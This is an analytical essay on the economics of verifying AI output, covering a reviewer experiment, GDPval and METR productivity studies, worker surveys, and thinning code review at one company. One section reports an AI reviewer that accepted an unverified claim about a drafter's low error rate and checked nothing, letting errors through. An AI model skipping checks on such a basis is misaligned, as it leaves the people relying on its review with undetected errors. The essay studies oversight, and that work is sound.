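The reviewer's instructions set the time for each lookup at three minutes and the time lost to each missed error at ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief therefore took 27 minutes, which saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

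In one part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied it. As the model predicts, the reviewer checked more when errors were more common, but in 96% of the 120 reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it looked up every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them. The reviewer seems to have compared only a full check with no check, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors.

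The other part was the over-trust comparison, in which the reviewer believed that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. Under the values given in the instructions, this false belief saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but errors escaped in 22.5% of briefs and caused an average of 135 minutes of damage per brief. Given its belief, the reviewer reasoned soundly, because 3% is below the 4.5% error rate at which a full check becomes worthwhile.

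Warning the reviewer made little difference. Lijo repeated the test but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing. Errors got past the reviewer in 17.5% of briefs.

People may well behave differently, because they get tired and bored, and hardly any employee is given a written price for each minute of checking and each error they miss. The result is also weak evidence about other AI models. The errors were planted, which may have made them easier to catch than natural ones. The reviewer was especially good at noticing one kind, in which a figure was copied from another company and so appeared twice in the same brief.

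The test could not show whether errors escape at a constant rate, as they do in the table above. Nine lookups cover every figure, so a reviewer who makes all nine misses nothing, but in the model a search is never complete. The test also could not show whether reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, because the set of briefs with a 2% error rate was so small that it contained no errors, and the 5% set contained one.

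### When skipping the check is right

By Lijo's rule, a worker should stop checking once the draft error rate is below q†. Somebody has to audit drafts and count the errors to know when that is true. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k independent drafts are all clean is (1 − q)^k. At an error rate of q† = 0.85%, this chance falls below 5% at 352 drafts, so a worker who has audited 352 drafts and found no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. In general, reaching this confidence takes about 3/q† clean audits.

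If an escaped error wasted a hundred hours instead of ten, the threshold would be 0.08% and it would take about 3,600 clean audits, instead of 352, to justify skipping the check. In the original ten-hour example, finding one error among the audited drafts raises the requirement to about 560 audits. An auditor who catches only half of the errors needs twice as many clean results to support the same conclusion.

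Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors in the 140 briefs it drafted for Lijo's experiment, so its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile, and about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to establish that. Establishing a rate below the 0.85% threshold would have taken more than 140. The briefs also came from only 20 sets of filings, so they weren't fully independent, and the result applies only to this kind of brief. Having the stronger model review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having that model write the briefs by itself, took 3.2 times as long and corrected nothing.

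Workers can review drafts selectively if they can tell which ones are risky. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested how much review this could save. He ran six document tasks from regulated finance, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling balances, on four AI models, and calculated how much of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors within 1%.

When the AI gave only its answers, the reviewer had no basis for choosing which to check and had to inspect them all. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing inspection fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, which is a fair test of how it would work in practice.

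These are calculations about AI output, though, and no people did any reviewing. The stated confidence was also a weak guide, averaging 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong answers. For summaries of real filings, the average across configurations was 0.52, too low to help anyone decide what to skip. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that a researcher named Moehring suggested automating decisions where the AI is confident and moving human attention to harder cases. Ahuja's results suggest that this could save a lot of checking on some tasks but would be a mistake on others.

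### When the worker doesn't pay for the errors

So far the worker has counted a client's lost hour as their own, but many workers have less reason to care. Suppose an escaped error wastes 600 minutes in total, but the worker expects to lose only 60 of them. The worker's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%. Such a worker would stop checking an AI that errs in one draft out of ten, and learning the true error rate wouldn't change that.

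Getting people to check AI output by paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as AI improves. Checking changes the result only when the AI has made an error. If the AI makes an error in one of every thousand drafts, the reward for a correct result must be at least a thousand times the cost of a check to make checking worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Cachon on the same problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

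Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study what happens when workers also choose whether to use AI in the first place. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to the AI without checking, or hand it to the AI and check the result. Let p_w be the worker's chance of getting the task right by hand, p_a the AI's chance, and φ(s) the chance that checking effort s detects an AI error. A worker who finds an error redoes the task, so the chance of success with AI is

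p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · p_w

Workers weigh the benefit of checking against their own effort. Their employer cares more about success and less about the workers' effort, and can see only the outcome.

Small differences between workers can lead to very different choices. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and a success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure. Using the AI unchecked instead of doing the task by hand therefore reduces the worker's expected value from the result by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units. Suppose two workers are both so bad at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worthwhile for them. If doing the task by hand takes one of them 1.5 units of effort and the other 1.3, the first hands everything to the AI and the second hands over nothing. The first worker's choice saves 1.5 units of effort, but the employer, who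 values a success at 26 units, loses an expected 2.6 units.

A better AI can make this worse. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by using it unchecked. A worker for whom the manual work takes 1 unit of effort now switches from working by hand to using the AI unchecked, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This can't happen in Lijo's model, where everyone already uses the AI. In that model, a better AI never leads to more errors as long as κ stays the same and the worker reads to the end.

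Huang and colleagues prove that the switch between manual work and delegation is sudden, because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated. A worker who gains from delegating some of the work therefore gains most from delegating all of it. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual in their main model, where workers check a little at first and then more as they get better at spotting errors. A sudden switch there requires another assumption, such as that the first few minutes of a check find almost nothing. Lijo's AI reviewer did jump between no checking and full checking, but this assumption doesn't explain the jump, because the reviewer's first lookup was the most productive.

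The switches are also less sudden in practice if tasks vary in difficulty or if workers find it awkward to delegate everything. When Huang and colleagues tried both changes, the boundaries became smoother, but some workers still got worse results with AI. The model leaves out learning, so a worker in it who suffers from an unchecked error won't check more carefully next time.

The researchers illustrated their model by fitting it to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173, but got every finding right in 39.5% of cases instead of 44.7%. The difference is only two cases, too few to conclude that AI did any harm. According to the fitted model, the clinician spent most of the assisted time checking but caught just 9% of the AI's errors. If that estimate is right, the clinician checked ineffectively rather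 than skipping checks. But the model also implies that this clinician should have ignored the AI altogether, and the researchers don't present the exercise as evidence for the model.

### Why firms might deploy unchecked work

An employer can require checks that its workers would rather skip, but it may not want those checks either. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will increasingly use unverified AI output, because AI lowers the cost of automating work much faster than the cost of verifying it.

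They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so ten times the computing power makes tasks ten times as difficult affordable. The cost of verifying it is

expert's wage × time until errors come to light / expert's experience

More computing power doesn't lower any of these. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a human's wage, and verifies the result when verification costs less than the most it is willing to pay for safety. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks are worth automating but not worth verifying. Catalini and colleagues call this area the "Runaway Risk Zone".

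Firms spend less on checking when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an AI drafts a contract for a firm, and a $300 review would prevent an expected $1,000 of damage, of which the firm would bear $200. Skipping the review saves the firm $100 on balance but costs everyone else an expected $800. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make the firm pay for more of the damage and so make it willing to spend more on checking.

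Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of verifying leaves out how often the AI is wrong. A task falls into the risk zone if it is expensive to verify, even if the AI almost never makes a mistake on it. Under Lijo's rule, leaving such work unchecked can be right. Catalini and colleagues separately account for how well AI systems follow human intentions, which reduces the harm from unverified work, but only for the whole economy and not for individual tasks. The size of the risk zone is therefore a poor measure of how much damage unchecked work does.

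The argument also depends on verification staying expensive, but Ahuja found that for some document tasks, citations and stated confidence halved the amount a person would have to review. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools can lower the cost, and they name protein structures and mathematical proofs as results that are easy to verify. They don't measure how fast either cost is changing, so they assume rather than show that the gap will widen.

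The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how expertise affects the cost of verification. In the core model, experience lowers the cost, and automation raises it by removing the junior work through which people gain experience. In a later extension, experience raises the cost because experts' wages rise faster than their efficiency. Whether training more experts would help depends on which account is right, and the paper has no data on that.

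Finally, they expect firms to replace human checkers with AI ones and warn that this creates false confidence, because an AI checker will share the blind spots of the AI it checks. They represent this with a penalty that they assume is large. Ahuja's results offer some support. Having a model re-read its own output more than doubled the processing time compared with just asking for an answer, and he found no gain in accuracy. Lijo's AI reviewer, however, corrected every error that its lookups exposed, even though Anthropic made both the reviewer and the drafter. Its test was easier, because each lookup showed it the original filing.

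## How productivity studies measure review time

An employer applying a model like Lijo's to a real office would need to know how long people spend checking, and few productivity studies record that. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers published between 2022 and 2025. Nine timed tasks, four counted commits and one counted lines of code, but none of these measures shows how much of the work was checking.

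OpenAI's GDPval reports speedups for the same AI drafts with and without review, which shows how much the measured gain can depend on how a study treats review.

### GDPval with and without review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Each task requires finished work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled AI and human versions. They preferred GPT-5's version to the human expert's 39% of the time.

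Human experts took 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 took about four and a half, which is a 90-fold speedup. The 100-fold speedup in OpenAI's announcement is also a ratio of human time to model time.

Patwardhan and colleagues then worked out what would happen if an expert used the drafts. The expert gets one draft from GPT-5, spends 109 minutes reviewing it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough, which happens 61% of the time. The expected time is

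4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

and the speedup is 404/360, or 1.12. The 90-fold figure treats almost 400 minutes per task as saved. Reviewing uses up 109 of those minutes and redoing failed drafts uses up another 246, which leaves 44 minutes, or 11% of the time the task takes by hand.

The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. With a 39% success rate this takes 2.6 drafts on average, each with its own review, for a total of 291 minutes and a speedup of 1.39. The paper gives the same calculations for three older OpenAI models:

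| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's work | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one draft and then by hand | Speedup, new drafts until one is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Counting review time reverses the ranking of the models. GPT-4o is by far the fastest when only running time is counted, but an expert who used it and reviewed its work would finish later than one who worked alone. When a review takes 109 minutes, trying GPT-5 first saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts are good enough.

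### How firm the GDPval figures are

The speedup is 1.12 if an expert who rejects a draft starts again from nothing. Lijo calculates that if experts could instead fix every failed draft instantly, the task would take 113.5 minutes and the speedup would be 3.56, so the true figure for this workflow lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper limit doesn't depend on how good the drafts are. Review alone takes 27% as long as doing the task by hand, so even a perfect model that answered instantly couldn't make the work more than 3.7 times as fast.

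The true figure is probably well inside Lijo's range, because many of the rejected drafts were usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the expert redid only the drafts rated bad or catastrophic, the average task would take about 185 minutes, a speedup of 2.2. But the expert would then be handing over some work worse than their own, so some of the extra speed would come from lower standards.

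Another simplification overstates the time GPT-5 saves. The published figures multiply the average failure rate by the average task length, but the models did best on tasks under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. Longer tasks therefore need redoing more often, so redoing takes more than 246 minutes per task on average. If it took 18% more, the 44-minute saving would disappear.

The comparison also leaves out review of the human expert's work, though the paper acknowledges that a supervisor would often review it too. If every task the expert writes by hand, including the redone ones, gets a 109-minute review, unaided work takes 513 minutes and assisted work 426, and the speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.20.

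The 109 minutes is itself an approximation, measured as the time experts took to grade a task for the first time. They were comparing at least two pieces of work and writing down their reasons, which may take longer than reading one draft. But someone can pick the better of two reports without tracing every number to its source, while a reviewer who has to sign the report might want to trace them all.

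Finally, the calculation assumes that the reviewer never misses a bad draft. The experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or nearly 2% of all its drafts, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If review let through one extra bad piece of work per hundred tasks, the saving of 44 minutes per task would be worthwhile only if each one took less than about 73 hours to fix. GDPval gives a time saving, τ, but has no data on the excess errors that escape review, δ.

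GPT-5 is also an old model. A model whose drafts were good enough 80% of the time would give a speedup of about 2.1 with the same review time. But current models still produce work that needs review. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

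### What METR's recordings show

METR's trial with early-2025 tools is one of the few that measured reviewing directly. Its 16 developers recorded their screens during most tasks, and Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings, they analysed 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent the difference on prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and, to a small extent, doing nothing visible.

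Developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, and they spent 9% of their time on those tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 11% of the time the same work would have taken without AI, so even if this had taken no time, they would still have been about 8% slower with AI. The 9% doesn't include testing and debugging, which the researchers labelled separately. Some of that was surely checking too, so the full share of time spent checking is higher.

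Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and all said they had to modify its code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from Cursor, the AI code editor most of them used. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and writing it by hand, much like the GDPval expert who reviews a draft and then has to start again.

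METR's developers also had little reason to cut corners. METR paid them $150 an hour however fast they worked, because it feared that a bonus for finished tasks would lower their standards. They were also submitting code to projects they had worked on for five years on average, where colleagues would inspect it. By contrast, Peng and colleagues asked the programmers in their Copilot trial to finish as quickly as possible.

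If the developers had checked AI code less carefully than their own, reviewers might have sent more of it back. In METR's public data, Lijo found 230 tasks with a record of the time spent on fixes after review. Developers spent 14.9 minutes on these fixes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 0.6 minutes less with AI to 12.1 minutes more. It is also small compared with the average task time of two hours. Time spent on fixes doesn't account for any errors that the reviewers missed.

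Lijo's reanalysis also shows that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is measured. The "19% slower" figure describes the effect on a typical task, but measured by total hours, the developers took 24% longer with AI. Each developer did each task only once, either with or without AI, so it's impossible to tell which tasks the AI helped with. The data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

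### Newer trials

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 47 of them new to the study. By February it was planning to change the design, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

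METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this largely on conversations with them and calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

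The spread of coding agents also made the time records less reliable. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Review time is as hard to record as time spent on any other activity, because a developer who switches between two agents' output may not know how long each task took. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, such as in how many tests they wrote. So even if the trial had measured time savings exactly, it would not have measured them at equal quality.

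A more recent pilot avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This comes closer to measuring time saved at equal quality because it compares how long each group took to reach the same result, although a program's running time doesn't reveal every mistake in it. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it shows how much one model improves on another, not how much time AI saves in total.

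### People's own estimates

According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), self-reports are the most common kind of evidence about software developers' productivity. The first METR trial shows that they can be wrong. Its developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after it had slowed them down, they still believed it had saved them almost that much.

The same developers reported their working time accurately. On tasks with a usable recording, the slowdown was 24% based on their self-reported times and 25% based on the lengths of the recordings. They misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which they never observed. People have to make that same estimate when a survey asks how much time AI saves them.

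Participants may have overlooked the time they spent reviewing, but the trial doesn't establish this. Some said that working with AI felt like less effort, so they could also have mistaken easier work for faster work.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR suggests that people now do things that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. AI doesn't save days of work on a dashboard if nobody would have built it without AI.

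Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the sample may not be typical. The survey also asked how respondents review what the AI produces, which would help explain the gains they reported, but METR has not yet analysed those answers.

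The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from Danish workers to administrative records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, and the records showed no clear effect on earnings or hours. The 3% is a share of all working time, including the many hours in which people don't use AI, so it isn't directly comparable to the 40% in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. For example, someone who halves the time spent on tasks that fill 6% of the week saves 3% of the week.

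The 3% is self-reported, and the administrative records don't confirm it. Tax and employment data show what people earned and how long they worked, not how long they spent writing a report or whether they checked it. A worker who saved an hour and spent it on other tasks looks the same in the records as one who saved nothing.

Instead of asking users, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and how long it took with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI reduced the time by about 80%. Anthropic acknowledges that the conversations don't show what people do afterwards, including how long they spend checking the answer.

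That omission could greatly affect the estimate. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes of work. If review took 27% of the unaided time, as in GDPval, it would add 24 minutes and reduce the saving to 53%, before counting any time spent redoing drafts. The true effect may be smaller, because some users check answers during the conversation and many of the tasks may be easier to check than GDPval's. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from high estimates, so it deserves credit for disclosing the omission, but the 80% is best read as the saving before most of the checking.

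### Surveys that subtract checking time

Two software companies published surveys in 2026 that count checking time, and their results were much less favorable. Workday reported that employees spend nearly 40% of the time AI saves them on rework, such as correcting errors and verifying output. In Foxit's survey, executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but they spent 4 hours and 20 minutes a week checking its output, for a net gain of 16 minutes. Other office workers reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours and 50 minutes on checking, a net loss of 14 minutes.

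Foxit and Workday both sell software with AI features. Foxit's is for working with PDFs and other documents, and Workday's is for managing staff and finances. Both companies stand to gain if customers conclude that ordinary chatbots need a lot of checking and that a product built for the job would need less. The respondents' answers may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at the arithmetic.

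The net figures are correct only if people left checking out when they said how much time AI saved them. The careful analyst in Lijo's example saved 56 minutes on the brief, after accounting for the roughly 28 minutes spent checking and correcting the draft. The analyst would most naturally report a saving of 56 minutes and, if then asked how long the checking takes, would answer 28 minutes. Subtracting the 28 minutes from the 56 counts the checking twice and gives a net saving of 28 minutes, half the true figure.

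Foxit's executives might therefore be saving between 16 minutes and 4.6 hours a week, even if their estimates were accurate. The lower figure is right if they counted only the time saved in producing a draft, and the higher one if they counted the time saved on the whole job. Some respondents probably meant one and some the other. Workday's 40% has the same problem, though less so for errors found later, which people may not have considered when they estimated their savings.

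Subtracting all the time spent checking AI drafts can also understate the time AI saves, because some of that checking replaces checking people would have done on their own and their colleagues' work. Only the additional checking reduces the saving.

A better survey would ask how long a recent task took, including checks and corrections, and how much of that time was spent checking. METR's developers could answer the first question accurately. The time without AI would still need a source other than memory, such as a comparison group or records from before the tool was introduced.

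### Large gains with no recorded review

GDPval gives the strongest support to Karen Feigh's argument that verifying AI output often offsets the gains from using it, since review and redoing took up nearly all of the time GPT-5 seemed to save. METR's recordings support it less, because reviewing accounted for only part of the extra time, and the Foxit figures can't support it until somebody establishes what the respondents had already subtracted. The share of the savings lost to checking also depends on the task. If review takes a quarter as long as the work itself, AI can save a lot of time when most drafts pass, but it saves none when fewer than a quarter pass and the rest have to be redone by hand.

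Proper checking takes time, which limits how large a believable speedup can be. If a consultancy claimed that AI had made its staff five times as fast at tasks like those in GDPval, it would be claiming to finish an average task in 81 minutes, which is less than the 109 minutes that experts spent on review alone.

When a firm records little review time, it may be that nobody is checking, but there may also be a good explanation. The firm might have automatic tests or links to sources that make review much quicker, or it might have audited enough drafts to know that some kinds don't need review. The checking might also happen outside the measured time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that code reviews took longer after firms adopted AI agents, and that this kept some of the programmers' gains from turning into finished software.

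Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. On METR's website, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done, which would be a large gain but far less than eightfold. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent reading the code before it was merged.

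## Code review when AI writes more of the code

If programmers merge several times as much code as they used to, the colleagues who review their pull requests have to read several times as much or read it less carefully. Reviewers look for bugs, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists other purposes, including spreading knowledge of the code through the team, helping new members learn, and giving the team control over what goes in. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which software had fewer defects after release when more people took part in reviewing it.

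A team can keep code review and still lose much of its benefit. An approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or ten seconds. The only person who looks at a change may be the one who asked the AI for it, or a bot may comment in a colleague's place. A count of merged pull requests doesn't distinguish these cases from careful review by a colleague. But an approval without comments doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the check, since they may have found nothing wrong.

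Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code review in open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, a second person continued to review about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for these pull requests, and to 36% for those with detected AI use. By mid-2026, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. Some of the fall in the comment rate may reflect wordier code rather than less attention, since the same number of comments then covers more lines.

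### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized company through this change. The company, which they don't name, sells a customer-support platform to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company let them use AI coding tools without a spending limit. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

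The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

Some of that growth might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They estimated that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as a jump when the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use.

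The build-up is less certain than the jump, because productive developers also use AI more. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could be due to chance. The difference between 1.46 and 2.09 comes from growth that reached all developers at once, mostly in early 2026. Better AI models may have caused some of it, but the data can't separate their effect from that of anything else that changed then. AI's total effect is therefore between about 1.5 times, if it caused none of the shared growth, and 2.09 times, if it caused all of it.

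Developers don't seem to have split their work into more pull requests, even though a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure how useful the added code was.

### Three times the code, one and a half times the reviewers

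The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
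| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, silent approvals from 50 to almost 150, and pull requests that no human reviewed from 11 to about 100. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment.

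Special trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to explain the thinner review. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those with the company's "created by AI" label were as likely as others to get a human review after the target was set. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a decision. If reviewers had trusted AI code more, it would have drawn fewer comments and faster decisions. The more likely cause is the amount of code waiting for review.

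### How faster drafting overloads reviewers

The queueing model by Bartolucci and Vivo shows why a doubled load can force reviewers to change how they work. It treats reviewers' attention as a fixed number of hours and uses a standard formula for how long a task waits before someone starts on it:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per task

Here ρ (rho) is the share of available hours that incoming work takes up, and c² measures how much the time varies from task to task.

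Suppose a reviewer has time for 20 pull requests a week, at half an hour each. If eight arrive every week, ρ is 0.4 and the first term of the formula is 0.67. If AI helps colleagues write twice as many, ρ rises to 0.8 and the first term to 4, so the average pull request waits six times as long. A reviewer who used to get 12 a week would now get 24, four more than they have time for, and the backlog would grow every week.

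The reviewer can spend more hours on reviews, hand some of them to others, or spend less time on each pull request. Cutting the time from 30 minutes to 15 brings ρ back to its old level and makes the wait half as long as it was before AI, but each change then gets half as much checking.

He and colleagues found signs of the same process at the company. They tracked how long the slowest tenth of pull requests took from first commit to merge. As the volume grew during 2025, this time rose to at least 66 hours, then fell again in 2026. For pull requests with a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall time fell because fewer pull requests went through review with human comments and the company had started to approve some automatically after an AI review, not because reviewers had become faster at commenting.

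Less checking can later lengthen the queue again, because missed errors return as repairs. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, AI cuts the average time per task from 60 minutes to 51. Most tasks then take half an hour but a few take far longer, so the variability of task times (c²) rises from 0.1 to 1.25. If manual work would fill half of the team's time, the average wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only if manual work would fill more than about 76% of the team's time. These figures assume that repairs return to the same team and that AI doesn't change the number of tasks, but at the company that number clearly grew.

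### Reverts and repairs stayed flat

If the thinner review had let through many more faulty changes, the company's developers should have had to undo or repair more of them. He and colleagues looked for both. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. To look for repairs, the researchers checked whether the developer who wrote a merged change opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. Developers did this 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes than after others. But they also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

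The researchers take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they don't support a stronger conclusion. Counts of reverts and quick fixes miss undiscovered defects, production incidents, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company may have put the AI label on safer changes. Rapid growth in other pull requests also lowers the share that are reverts. The test for repairs counts only fixes by the original author, and the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

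The researchers also estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

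Even if the error rate per change had stayed the same, total errors would have grown with the volume of changes. A company that merges three times as many changes at the same error rate ships three times as many faults to its customers, along with three times as many improvements.

### How far the gain depended on thinner review

He and colleagues can't say how much of the extra output the company would have kept if it had gone on reviewing code as before. They compare developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same month. Both groups got automated review at about the same time, and after June 2025 bots reviewed 82% of pull requests, regardless of who had written them. Any boost this gave to everyone cancels out in the comparison, so it is included in the 2.09 figure but not in the 1.46.

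The 1.46 doesn't measure the gain that would have remained under full review, because developers produced the extra code at a company where most of it could be merged without a human comment. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, reviewers would have had to comment on about 121 for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, nearly twice the 65 they did comment on. Reviewers at this company are also developers, so the extra reviewing would have taken some time from their own coding. The researchers had no comparison group of developers who used AI heavily while their colleagues reviewed everything in the old way.

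The records also don't include how many minutes people spent reading code, which an estimate would need most. They include the hours between a first review and a merge, but a pull request can sit untouched for most of that time. The company could have measured how much of the gain relied on thinner review by keeping the old review standard in some randomly chosen repositories and comparing their output with the rest. A blind audit of code from both groups would have shown whether thinner review let through more errors.

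### Whether reviewers get used to AI code

Reviewers might also relax because they have seen a lot of AI code and little of it was bad. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 11,429 reviews from public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI coding agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

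Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28% approved less often. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't getting more lenient in general. The AI-written changes weren't getting smaller either.

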